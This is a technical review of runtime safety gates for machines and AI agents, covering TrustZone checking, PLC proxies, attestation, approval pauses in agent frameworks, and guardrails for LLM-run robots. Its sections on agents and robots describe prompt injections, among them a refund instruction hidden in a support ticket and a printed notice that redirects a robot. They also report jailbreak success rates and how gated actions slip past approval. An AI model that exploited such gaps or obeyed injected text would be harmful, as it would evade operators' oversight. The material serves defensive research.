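Many ARM processors have a protected zone, called TrustZone, with memory and devices that the ordinary operating system cannot access. Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, put the gate in this zone. Their system, SCATE, compares a command with the machine's state before the command goes to the motor. For example, if a line-following rover has drifted left of the line, the only valid steering command is to the right.

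Entering the protected zone is slow, taking about 66 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi used in the tests. The test rover sends four commands in each 200-millisecond control cycle, but checking all four takes 261 milliseconds. SCATE therefore checks a random selection, so that an attacker cannot know which commands will go unchecked. It uses game theory to set the odds, and designers can have the more important commands checked more often.

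Hasan and Mohan ran 1,000 trials on each of four machines, with at most half of the commands checked. The delays in the table are how long SCATE took to detect the attack.

| Machine | Commands checked per cycle | Length of cycle | Average delay | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 2 of 4 | 200 ms | 1 cycle | 3 cycles (0.6 s) |
| Quadcopter controller | 2 of 5 | 200 ms | 2 cycles | 8 cycles (1.6 s) |
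| Robot arm | 2 of 4 | 250 ms | 3 cycles | 12 cycles (3 s) |
| Syringe pump | 3 of 7 | 300 ms | 2 cycles | 8 cycles (2.4 s) |

Checking every command would have caught each attack within one cycle, but it made the control program miss its deadline on all four machines. The program met its deadline on all four with SCATE.

SCATE leaves some commands unchecked, and Hasan and Mohan acknowledge in their discussion that an attacker can send false commands in place of these. The abstract's claim that only verified commands are ever sent to the physical system is therefore overstated, and SCATE fails the no-bypass condition by design. Hasan and Mohan reply that machines have inertia, so a drone whose propellers stop does not fall to the ground at once. This is reasonable, but they would need to compare the delay with the time each machine takes to leave its recoverable set. The argument also fails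 for a syringe pump, because any medicine delivered during the delay stays in the patient.

Suppose the cart had a 200-millisecond cycle and each hostile command had an even chance of going unchecked. Seven full cycles fit into 1.46 seconds, and the chance that seven hostile commands in a row all go unchecked is 1 in 128. But blocking one command does not remove the attacker, who can send another in the next cycle. The first detection should therefore trigger a lasting response, such as a switch to a backup controller. SCATE currently only blocks the command, though the paper mentions alarms and substitute commands as alternatives.

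The tests also used attacks that the checking rules were written to recognise, and the analysis assumes a checker that makes no mistakes. The delays therefore show the effect of checking only some commands, but are little evidence of how well the rules would catch an unfamiliar attack.

Hasan and Mohan suggest collecting several commands and entering the protected zone once for all of them. Since most of the overhead comes from entering, this might let the rover check all four commands in time on the same hardware, provided that it can hold each command until all four are ready.

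### Supplying a command that never arrives

Blocking commands is enough if the actuator does something safe when it receives none, as when a spring closes a valve. Many valves instead stay in their last position. If a tank is filling through such a valve and a hacked controller never sends the command to close it, a gate that can only block commands cannot stop the tank from overflowing.

Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, built a gate that can also send its own commands. It is a separate device, or proxy, between an industrial controller and everything the controller sends messages to. In each short cycle, the controller reads the sensors, runs its program and sends its commands. The proxy passes these commands on as long as they comply with a fixed rule. If one breaks the rule, the proxy suppresses the controller's remaining output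 for that cycle and completes the cycle with a safe sequence of commands.

The design uses a restricted kind of edit automaton, a type of monitor that Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed. Lanotte and colleagues prove that the proxy never changes a run that obeys the rule, never lets through one that breaks it and, under mild conditions on timing, never gets stuck. The monitor cannot stop time from passing, but because it can insert commands, it can enforce some deadlines by carrying out the required action itself before they expire.

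The test plant was a simulated water treatment system with three tanks. Three Raspberry Pis acted as controllers, each behind a proxy on a programmable logic chip (FPGA). In the first attack, controller 1 worked normally for 500 seconds and then stopped sending commands to close the valve that feeds tank 2. The proxies were enforcing three rules:

- Controller 1 must keep its pumps off when tank 1 is full.
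- Controller 2 must ask controller 1 to close the valve when tank 2 is full.
- Controller 3 must run its pump when tank 3 is full.

Tank 2 overflowed even though all three rules held, because no rule required controller 1 to act on the request to close the valve. The researchers added a rule that every such request must lead to a close command in the same cycle. In the next test, the proxy sent the missing command and the tank did not overflow.

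In the second attack, controller 2 subtracted 30 from its reading of the water level, so it never sent the request to close the valve. Its proxy still had the correct reading and sent the request. Two further attacks were meant to wear out the valve by opening and closing it rapidly, and the last attack started a pump on an empty tank. The proxies prevented the damage in each case. They added almost no delay, since they ran at a million steps per second and the controllers ran at no more than a thousand.

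A proxy that can issue commands can do harm if its rule is wrong. To prevent wear, Lanotte and colleagues used a rule that forbids opening and closing the valve within the same ten seconds. If a request to close arrives shortly after the valve has opened, this rule conflicts with the one against overflow. Designers who want both rules would have to give one priority or leave enough spare room in the tank for ten more seconds of water. The researchers also acknowledge that noisy measurements could look like an attack and lead the proxy to make harmful corrections, and they leave plants with that much noise to future work.

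### "Trusted" means trusted at the last check

Another approach is to require proof that a possibly hacked computer's software is intact before the computer may act. In remote attestation, the computer produces evidence of what it is running, often signed by a dedicated security chip. A verifier compares this evidence with a list of approved software and usually returns a simple yes or no. But the evidence only describes the computer when it was measured, and an attacker may have broken in since.

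Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied this with a simulated emergency vehicle that asks a traffic signal for right of way. A real roadside computer decides whether to grant the request. For the request to be granted, the vehicle must be on an approved list and the latest evidence must show that the roadside computer itself is intact. The verifier collects new evidence every 2 seconds and tolerates gaps of up to 10 seconds.

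The researchers require the evidence to be valid, the decision to arrive before the vehicle does, and the evidence to be no older at the time of the decision than the time the vehicle had left when it made its request. If the vehicle is $d$ metres away at speed $v$, the last two requirements together become

$$\phi T + L \le \frac{d}{v}$$

where $T$ is the interval between checks, $\phi$ the fraction of it that has passed when the request arrives, and $L$ the time the decision takes.

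In 50 runs, a decision took 423 milliseconds on average, and 95% of decisions took no more than 559. At 110 km/h, the vehicle must therefore make its request at least 17 metres away if the evidence is new, 78 metres away if the evidence is 2 seconds old when the request arrives, and 323 metres away if it is 10 seconds old.

The researchers also calculated the result for 60 combinations of distance, speed and $\phi$. They counted a combination as usable if at least 95% of the measured decision times met the requirements. With checks every half second, 54 of the 60 were usable, compared with 46 at 2 seconds and 24 at 10 seconds. Every failure was due to old evidence, as no decision arrived too late. Making every decision take five times as long at the 2-second interval left 27 combinations usable, so the interval matters about as much as a very large change in decision speed, and it is much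 easier to change.

These counts depend on the chosen limit for the age of the evidence, which Nikou and colleagues call a policy choice. That choice is rather odd, because the chance that someone has hacked the roadside computer in the last two seconds doesn't depend on how fast an ambulance is approaching. The recoverable set is a better basis for the limit. For the cart, evidence every 2 seconds would be too slow, because an attacker who broke in just after a check could make a crash unavoidable in 1.46 seconds. The evidence ages are calculated from the interval, because the verifier records times only to the nearest second.

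Nikou and colleagues ran two attacks on the real equipment. The system rejected an unapproved vehicle unit, and at the next measurement it detected a change to a protected file on the roadside computer. But the verifier and the program that acts on its verdict ran on that same computer, and the researchers point out that an attacker with full control of it can ignore or suppress the verdict. They recommend running the verifier on a separate computer or having the traffic signal obtain the verdict itself.

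### Does hardware settle the matter?

In *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) argue that rules enforced by software alone may be possible to bypass. They propose moving the rules for coordinating several AI components onto a programmable logic chip. The chip would discard stale messages, hold back joint actions until enough components agree, and require human approval for sensitive steps. At a lower level, simple circuits near the actuators would limit quantities such as thrust. The proposal is a concept, without a prototype or measurements.

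The experiments above support part of the argument. If software on the helicopter's computer had been able to cancel the reset, the attacker would have won, and the roadside computer cannot be relied on to act on a verdict about itself. If an attacker may control everything on a computer, something outside the attacker's reach has to limit what that computer can do. That safeguard can run software. Abdi and colleagues' "hardware" timer is a small microcontroller with its own program, and it is secure because the main computer can send it only one number per restart.

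Separate hardware makes the trusted base smaller, but in some designs by less than it seems. Although the restart timer is tiny, the guarantee also depends on the operating system, the safety controller and the restart calculation, all of which must work correctly during every clean interval. The water plant's proxy has a smaller trusted base, since its guarantee depends only on its rule and the tools that turned the rule into a circuit.

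The components left in the trusted base can still fail. The restart method, SCATE and the proxy all assume that the sensors report correctly. If the cart's distance sensor reads 10 metres when the wall is 6 metres away, the true limit on hostile control is 0.83 seconds, but a timer that works perfectly would still allow 1.46 seconds. Abdi and colleagues therefore exclude attacks that jam sensors.

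The guarantee depends just as much on the model of the machine. If a wet floor halves the cart's braking, the limit is also 0.83 seconds, even with a correct sensor. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees become invalid when a machine differs significantly from its model. Designers can allow for this by assuming the weakest plausible braking, but the machine then spends more time under the backup controller.

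Hardware also enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one, as the overflow of tank 2 showed. In Borghoff and colleagues' design, the chip checks only a message's labels, such as the sender, the time and a confidence level, and not its content. Software supplies these labels, so a hacked component could attach a confidence of 99% to a harmful command, and the chip would correctly apply its threshold to a false number. The circuits near the actuators would still reduce the damage, but only for hazards that a simple limit can prevent.

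Finally, these defences depend on trusting whoever makes and programs the hardware. Nikou and colleagues exclude supply-chain attacks, and Abdi and colleagues assume that the stored software contains nothing malicious. If it contained a back door, every restart would reinstall it, and it would be active even during the clean interval. Memory that nobody can change remotely is a good defence against later intruders, but engineers who find a flaw in the safety controller must visit every machine to fix it.

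## Approval pauses in six AI agent frameworks

AI agent frameworks usually keep the gate inside the control computer, whereas designers who expect an attacker in that computer put the gate outside it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, and carries them out using pieces of software called tools. The framework runs the tools, often several at once, and can stop them through a request for a person's approval, a cancel command or a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, the independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested whether these controls work in six widely used frameworks.

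### What an operator would expect

Khan tested four clauses about gated actions, meaning those that an operator relies on the controls to hold back:

1. No gated action takes effect between the approval request and the decision.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. When a paused run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. Once the framework has reported that a run is cancelled or out of time, no further action of that run takes effect.

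The frameworks do not formally guarantee any of this. Khan infers the clauses from the controls' names and from documentation, such as LangGraph's description of a way to "pause graph execution at specific points". A violation therefore contradicts what operators would reasonably expect, but may not be a bug.

Each test was a small workflow of ordinary functions. Khan left out the language model because its randomness would have made the results harder to interpret. Khan defined beforehand what would count as a violation, and every tool wrote a log entry when its action became irreversible, so the order of the entries showed whether a violation had occurred.

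### A refund during the pause

Suppose an agent is handling a customer's complaint. One branch of its workflow asks a manager to approve a refund, while a parallel branch issues the refund. The framework then does the following:

1. It starts both branches in the same step.
2. The first branch reaches the approval request and pauses.
3. The second branch keeps running and sends the refund.
4. The step ends, and the framework reports that the run is waiting for a decision.
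5. The manager rejects the refund, but the money has already gone.

The refund goes out before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject it, so a manager who responded faster could not prevent it. All five frameworks that request approval before an action failed this test. Two are the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, so the result covers four independent designs. The sixth framework, CrewAI, requests feedback only after a tool has run.

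| Framework | Parallel action during the pause | Action repeated on resuming | Action after cancelling | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No prior approval | No result | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout only after the action |
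| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the Python frameworks, the actions that ran after cancellation came from tools in worker threads. These threads run alongside the main program, and Python cannot interrupt them from outside. Actions were repeated because LangGraph restarts a paused piece of the workflow from its beginning, so anything that piece did before the approval request happens again.

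A developer can avoid the leak by placing the refund after the approval request in the same branch. Khan ran 1,000 random workflows on LangGraph and found that none of the 363 actions that depended on the approval took effect during the pause, while all 577 actions that ran in parallel with the request, in the same step, took effect. The request therefore holds back the actions that depend on it but does not pause the whole run. In many agents, however, the language model decides which calls to make in parallel, so the developer cannot rely on a safe order.

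### How often models trigger the leak

Khan wrote ten tasks and ran each 100 times per model to measure how often the model requested a gated action in the same turn as a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. Llama 3.3 70B almost never did so through one service but did in 8% of usable runs through another, so the choice of service can affect the rate.

In the next experiment, LangGraph executed plans from four models on three of the tasks that tended to produce this dangerous combination. In 300 runs per model, GPT-4o leaked in 133, Llama in 56, Claude in 26 and DeepSeek in none, for a total of 215 leaks in 1,200 runs. Every plan with the combination leaked, and LangGraph did nothing to stop it. The leak rate therefore depends on how often a model produces such plans, which may differ for newer models.

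Khan selected the tasks, so the overall rate of 18% does not estimate how often the problem occurs in everyday use. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks by other researchers, GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. They requested gated changes in 71 turns and never combined one with a lookup, so Khan describes the gap as latent. But 71 turns is a small sample, and the true rate could be as high as 4%.

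GPT-4o also requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns with gated changes. This is more serious than combining a change with a lookup, because pausing one change does not stop the other. When Khan gave it tasks that called for two independent changes, such as deploying software and announcing the release, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Attackers can also provoke the leak. When an instruction to issue a refund was hidden in a support ticket, four models produced the dangerous plan in 121 of 400 runs, and the refund went out during the pause in all 121.

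There is less evidence from actual use. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, but none describes an action that took effect while someone was still deciding whether to approve it.

### Valves and motors instead of refunds

None of these experiments involved a machine. But a framework runs a tool that starts a pump the same way it runs one that issues a refund, so the same leak should occur. While a run is paused for an operator to decide whether to open a drain valve, a parallel call could start the pump. The failure after cancelling may be worse, because a worker thread could keep sending motor commands after the screen shows that the run has ended.

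The analogy is limited because a refund takes effect at a single moment, while a motion lasts for seconds. A late stop command to the motor can therefore still prevent most of the harm, but Khan's clauses only rule out new actions. An approval pause also provides no fallback, so a vessel that is filling could overflow while the command to stop waits for approval. Many machines, however, have their own controller with limits that the framework cannot override, so a leaked command may do no damage.

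### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass. A small wrapper around each tool submits the action to SoundGate and performs it only if the reply is "release". Each submission identifies the run and carries a key for the action, such as "refund for order 123". SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
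2. If this action has already gone through in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

In the refund example, the parallel branch still runs, but its refund waits at the gate, where the manager's rejection now stops it. In the live experiment, the same 1,200 runs produced no leaks when their actions went through SoundGate. SoundGate also blocked, in all six frameworks, the violations Khan had found on the other tests.

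SoundGate holds the refund only because the developer has marked refunds as needing approval. It would release an unmarked action immediately, even during a pause. It also cannot detect a repeated action if the software creates a new key for every attempt. Separate intended actions do need separate keys, however. A robot may legitimately close its gripper 50 times in one run, and SoundGate will block all but the first closure unless each has its own key.

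If SoundGate is unreachable, the wrapper fails closed by refusing the action. An optional watchdog rejects any request that nobody has answered by a deadline, whereas the timer in the A330's old filter could let data through when it expired.

#### What Khan proved and what Khan tested

The computer-checked proofs cover a model of SoundGate's decision logic. One shows that the logic follows the rules when requests arrive one at a time, and another extends this to any number of runs and actions in any order. A program also searched all roughly 75 million states of a limited version and found no violation.

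The program that runs is separate from this model. Khan compared them by giving both the same 12 million random operations and by trying every operation in each of the 729 states of a very small configuration. The two never differed. Another tool checked the running code in small cases where two threads compete for access. These tests are thorough, but they do not prove that the program always matches the model. The proofs also do not cover the compiler, the standard library or the network connection.

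Random testing exposed an error in an early version, which could release an action twice if a client submitted it for approval and then resubmitted it as an action that needed no approval. The search of the model exposed another error.

#### The delay

In 20 τ-bench episodes with immediate approval, SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write and refused no legitimate writes. That delay is negligible in an episode of 30 to 40 seconds, but for a robot arm that receives a hundred target positions a second, it would take up 11% of each 10-millisecond cycle. If SoundGate must also save each decision to disk before replying, so that the record survives a crash, a single client waits about 10 milliseconds, which is the entire cycle. Such a gate is therefore better suited to a command like "start the pump" than to individual motor commands.

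#### The no-bypass condition

All of these results hold only if every action passes through SoundGate. A tool that a developer forgets to wrap can act without permission. Khan also used the operating system to block all network connections from the tools except the one to SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed.

Those network rules would not cover a motor controller on a USB cable, which a program typically reaches through a device file. Khan blocked similar local routes by also restricting files and system calls, and a developer would have to extend those restrictions to the device. The simplest solution may be to give SoundGate the only connection to the motor controller.

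### A valve approved just before an alarm

SoundGate releases an action once a person has approved it, but it does not check whether the conditions behind the approval still hold. Khan leaves that problem out of scope. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, proved that a gate that checks and acts in separate steps cannot solve it reliably.

Let $\mathrm{Adm}(s,a)$ mean that action $a$ is permissible when the system is in state $s$. The theorem states that every gate with separate steps has a possible run of the form

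$$s \xrightarrow{\ \text{check } a\ } s \xrightarrow{\ e\ } s^* \xrightarrow{\ \text{perform } a\ } \cdots \qquad \text{with } \mathrm{Adm}(s,a) \text{ true and } \mathrm{Adm}(s^*,a) \text{ false}$$

where $e$ is an event that the gate cannot prevent. The check is correct for the state it examines, but the action takes place in a different one. This also happened when operators of the Therac-25 edited a prescription after the beam task had read it.

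Suppose $a$ is the action of opening a feed valve into a vessel, and $a$ is allowed only while there is no pressure alarm. The alarm sounds at 6.8 bar.

| Time | Pressure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | 6.0 bar | The agent asks to open the valve, and the gate passes the question to an operator |
| 14:03:00 | 6.7 bar | The operator sees no alarm and approves |
| 14:03:00.5 | 6.8 bar | The alarm sounds |
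| 14:03:01 | 6.9 bar | The command reaches the valve, which starts to open |

The operator's decision was correct at 14:03:00, and the gate did what the operator had approved. But an engine command reached the actuator while the anomaly flag was up, so the guarantee failed even if it applies only while the flag is up.

A second check just before the command goes out would have caught this alarm, but it would miss one that sounded between that check and the command. A third check would leave the same kind of gap. More detailed rules or better data would not close it, because they improve the check without joining it to the action. The only complete solution is to make the check and the action one indivisible step, which Fernandez calls an atomic decision boundary.

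Fernandez proved that escalating to a person preserves the guarantee if and only if the final check and the action form a single step once the person's answer arrives. Approval should therefore be one of the conditions for opening the valve, along with the absence of an alarm, and the gate should test all the conditions in the same step that opens the valve.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. Fernandez assumes that outside events can happen at the worst possible moment and that nothing can delay them. If nothing else can change the state between the check and the action, there is no gap. Locks and database transactions can ensure this, and Fernandez counts them as ways to implement the single step.

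When events happen at random, the theorem still rules out a guarantee, but the risk may be tiny. If an alarm sounds once every 100 hours on average, the chance that one begins during a three-minute wait for approval is about 1 in 2,000. Rechecking 5 milliseconds before the command cuts that chance to about 1 in 70 million, so it is well worth doing. The calculation fails if the alarm and the command are connected, for example because a disturbance in the plant caused the agent to request the valve.

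### Keeping an approval valid

Some systems preserve a request while it waits for approval, but conditions can change before it runs. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that stores a tool call with all its parameters, lets the agent do other work, and resumes the call after approval. This ensures, for example, that a valve opens by the amount the operator approved, but the pressure may have changed in the meantime.

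For files and databases, a version number can reveal the change. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested an approval system by having one session request a write to a file and another session change the file before the write went ahead. The approval was still in force, so the system overwrote the newer version. This was a single live run, which shows only that the failure can happen. In 300 controlled cases, a gate that compared the file's version with the approved one blocked all 160 outdated writes and allowed all 140 valid ones.

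Zhang and colleagues argue that an expiry time cannot replace this comparison. A short limit rejects approvals from people who take time to think, and a long one lets through approvals that a quick change has already made out of date.

The gate must also check that the version in a request is the one the person saw when approving it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a case in which approval 3 applied to version 7 of a ticket and approval 4 to version 8, and someone then revoked approval 4. A gate that checks the approval and the version separately would pass a request combining approval 3 with version 8, because the approval is live and the version is current, even though no live approval covers version 8.

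Rechecking can make approvals useless when many requests compete for the same resource. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) compares rechecking with reserving what an action needs while a person decides. In a simulated payment system with shared team budgets, rechecking prevented overspending, but competing payments used up the money during the wait and invalidated every pending approval. Reservations kept every pending approval valid, but fewer unrelated payments went through during the one-second wait (12.4% with 64 teams, compared with 18.0% under rechecking).

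Invalid approvals also lead to new requests that people have to review. These lengthen the queue, and a longer queue, like the one that held up Waymo's cars, gives circumstances more time to change. Reservations avoid this and would suit some physical resources. For example, a gate could reserve a work area so that no other robot enters it while an operator considers a movement. Like SoundGate, this works only if every robot has to go through the gate.

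### A valve takes time to move

A physical machine can only approximate Fernandez's single step of check and command. Software can lock a database record until a transaction is complete, but it cannot lock the pressure in a vessel, which keeps rising while the gate checks it. Even if the software checks the conditions and issues the command in a single step, the valve is still moving seconds later, and an alarm may sound before it finishes. Zhang and colleagues note that some operations need their conditions to remain true after the check.

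A practical gate can leave a margin and keep checking while the valve moves. Let $p$ be the measured pressure, $r$ the fastest rate at which it can rise, $T$ the time between readings, $L$ the delay before the valve responds and $C$ the time it takes to close. The gate should keep the valve open, or allow it to open, only if

$$p + r\,(T + L + C) \le p_{\max}$$

The alarm in the example sounds at 6.8 bar, which leaves a margin of 1.2 bar below the 8 bar limit. The pressure can rise by at most 0.2 bar per second, and it can take 6 seconds to detect the rise and close the valve: half a second between readings, half a second of delay and 5 seconds of closing time. The valve that started to open half a second after the alarm broke the rule, but the pressure still stays within 8 bar if the gate signals the valve to close at the first reading above 6.8 bar.

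This is the same recoverable set, but it now accounts for the age of the information. As with the cart, the guarantee depends on the sensor and the model, here the value of $r$. The gate must also be able to close the valve without waiting for the agent or another approval. If closing took 40 seconds instead of 5, the margin would be 8.2 bar, which is more than the limit itself, so the gate could never allow the valve to open.

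## Robots and laboratory machines run by language models

The agents in Khan's experiments issued refunds, but language models now also plan the movements of robots and operate laboratory instruments. The model usually receives an instruction and a description of the scene and writes a plan, such as "go to the stove, pick up the pan, put it on the counter". Other software then turns each step into motor commands, so a gate can check the plan, the commands or both.

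Or's warehouse robot showed that checking the wording of the instruction is not enough. In their survey of robot safety, *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call for safeguards that check actions against physical limits while the robot runs.

### One gate for plans and one for motor commands

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate gates for plans and movements because they go wrong in different ways. A filter on movements can prevent a collision, but it cannot detect when handing someone a knife is a bad idea. A program that reasons about the situation may detect this, but it is too slow to prevent a collision.

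In one design, separate monitors assess what the robot perceives, plans and commands. A decision gate uses these assessments to approve a plan, request a new one or prompt the user to clarify the instruction. An action gate then limits each motor command, whichever plan it came from, for example by changing the path or reducing the speed. Every command must pass through this layer before it reaches the actuators.

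Two gates can also make a robot less safe if each applies its strictest rule. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot that is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze while holding the pan. They propose that the monitors instead respond to the danger by setting a region around the child that the robot must avoid, with a radius of 1 metre rather than the usual 0.3. If the action gate can maintain that distance, the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

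This position paper reports no experiments and acknowledges two difficulties. A decision gate that is itself a language model may have been trained on much the same data as the planner and may make the same mistakes. It may also still be computing its answer while the robot moves, so the paper suggests that the action gate apply cautious limits in the meantime.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built and tested, is a working example of a decision gate. It operates as follows:

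1. Before the robot starts, its designer writes general safety rules in ordinary language and lists the robot's functions. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, it builds a map of regions and objects, including which objects it can reach from each region.
3. A second language model reads the rules and the map, but never the user's instructions. It translates the rules into constraints for this particular scene.
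4. An ordinary program checks the planner's proposal against these constraints. If the plan complies, it goes ahead. If not, the program returns the constraints in place of the plan.

The constraints are in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. If someone is standing in the lobby, for example, the rule against harming people might become

$$\phi^{(1)} = \mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{lobby})$$

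where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\neg$ means "not". The program joins all the constraints into one formula, $\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$, and converts it into an automaton, a simple machine that moves from one state to another as it reads each step of the plan. A plan to go to the hall and then the lobby would fail at the second step.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always complies with $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the planner proposes. Like the flag reading, $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ is the gate's own record of what is dangerous. The proof does not cover step 3, where a language model may omit a constraint or write a wrong one. The failures in their tests came from that step, which in some scenes required the model to recognise that a hammer could serve as a weapon.

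The main tests used simulated maps and a planner based on GPT-4o. For each attack, the researchers tried 70 instructions for harmful behaviour in three types of environment. Without the gate, the strongest attack succeeded 92.3% of the time. With RoboGuard, the success rate depended slightly on what the attacker could access:

| What the attacker could access | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Only the planner without its gate | 2.3% |
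| The gate's inputs and outputs | 2.5% |
| The robot's map | 2.9% |
| The gate's constraints | 3.8% |
| The map and the gate's internal state | 5.2% |

The robot still completed all ten safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without the gate and failed with it. The attacks were five wordings each of seven behaviours, so they were not independent trials. Even if they had been, the true rate at which attacks succeed with the gate could be as high as 8%.

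In another test, the second language model had to write the constraints without first reasoning step by step, and the success rate of attacks in one environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The theorem holds for both versions, so protection also depends on how well the model writes the constraints, which the proof doesn't cover.

RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one demonstration, an attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard wrote a constraint and blocked the approach. If the mapping software had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have written the constraint and would have approved the plan, even with no fault in its own checking.

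### Why a later benchmark gave such different results

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared RoboGuard with five other gates in a household simulator, using 300 unsafe instructions, 300 safe ones and five attacks. The attacker could change what the robot was told, but not the robot's software or surroundings.

The two main measures are the share of attacks in which the gate never intervened and the share that ended in the intended hazard. The table shows three of the gates. RoboSafe checks every action just before the robot carries it out. The version of Llama Guard shown checks the text of the instruction before planning begins. The first figure in each cell is for GPT-4o as the planner and the second for DeepSeek-V3.2.

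| Gate | No intervention | Hazard occurred |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48% / 42% |
| RoboGuard | 82% / 93% | 24% / 24% |
| RoboSafe | 7% / 23% | 6% / 15% |
| Llama Guard | 40% / 40% | 20% / 18% |

The 82% overstates the failures, though it is much worse than RoboGuard's original results. Without any gate, 52% of the attacks caused no hazard, because the planner did not produce a harmful plan or the robot failed to carry it out. Even a perfect gate would have no reason to stop a harmless plan, but the benchmark counts every episode with a harmless plan as an attack that got past the gate.

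Even so, RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of the attacks, while 48% led to a hazard without a gate, so it must have missed many harmful plans. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap between this result and the original study's. Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven behaviours that mostly fit their three rules well, such as hitting a person or spying on one. The benchmark covers ten kinds of household danger, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. Many of these result from combinations of ordinary actions, such as putting something flammable next to a lit candle, and the gate can catch them only if its language model generates the right constraint.

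The hazard rate of 24% is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues credit replanning, in which RoboGuard rejects a plan and the planner writes a safer one. But a rejection is an intervention, so replanning cannot have helped in the 82% of episodes without one. Even if every intervention had prevented a hazard, the rate would have fallen only from 47.7% to 29.8%, but the measured rate was 23.9%. The gap is larger with DeepSeek-V3.2, where the same calculation gives 34.6% and the measured rate was 23.7%.

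Something else must therefore have lowered the number of hazards. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the GPT-4o planner faced about 1,500 attacks. The software may have counted an episode as an intervention only if RoboGuard ultimately stopped it, and not if a second plan got through. Replanning could then explain the low hazard rate, but the 82% would not measure how often the check missed an attack.

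RoboSafe had by far the lowest hazard rate with GPT-4o, but it barely distinguished attacks from harmless requests. It intervened in 93% of the attacks and blocked 91% of the safe instructions, so the robot completed only 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a gate. Llama Guard distinguished attacks from safe instructions much better, stopping 60% of the former and fewer than 3% of the latter, but a fifth of the attacks still ended in a hazard.

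RoboSafe checks every action against conditions that a language model writes. Wang and colleagues consider these conditions too sensitive, and checking every action also gives RoboSafe more chances to stop a safe task. If a safe task has ten actions, each with an independent 20% chance of a false alarm, the gate has an 89% chance of interrupting it. Checking only the plan avoids many of these false alarms, but each replanning gives a bad plan another chance to pass the gate.

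The gates that called a general language model were all too slow to check motor commands. RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds per safe task and RoboSafe took 22.8, whereas AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules, took almost no time. But AgentSpec failed to intervene in 80% of the attacks, and 36% of all attacks ended in a hazard. These results support using a slow gate to check the plan and a fast one to enforce simple physical limits.

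### Safe actions that nobody authorised

A plan can pass every safety check and still be wrong. For example, a hospital robot delivering medicine to nurse station 101 may pass a printed notice with instructions to use station 103 instead. The route to station 103 may be safe, but the operator never approved delivery there.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) adds a gate that checks each of the planner's proposals against a mission the operator has digitally signed. The mission specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, numerical limits and an expiry time. The robot acts only if the proposal fits the mission and a separate safety gate also accepts it. Text that the camera reads can influence what the planner proposes, but it cannot change the destination in the signed mission.

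Unusually, Chepuri and Srivastava list what their guarantee depends on. The trusted base includes the software that turns the request into a mission, the signing keys, both gates, the record of used missions, the clock, the software that estimates the robot's state, and the emergency controller, but not the language model. They assume that an attacker controls the planner and everything the robot reads or hears, but cannot obtain the operator's key, alter the trusted base, or bypass the gates to send commands to the motors.

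Some items on this long list are hard to verify. If the robot's position estimate is room 101 when the robot is in room 103, the gate will approve an action in the wrong room. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge this and restrict their proofs to what the mission and the gate's data contain.

The gate is fail-closed, so it rejects an action if the signature is invalid, a field is missing, the robot's state data is out of date, or the gate's own software reports an error. If the gate crashes, the controller must not execute the model's raw output. Since refusing every action could leave a robot in a dangerous position, the designers allow a few emergency actions that need no new approval. Their examples are stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help.

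No emergency action is always right, so each has its own conditions. Releasing force helps if the robot has trapped someone's hand, but it may drop a load. Returning to a safe position requires the robot to know where it is, so it doesn't help when the anomaly is in the position estimate. Asking for help is the only listed action that involves no decision about the motors.

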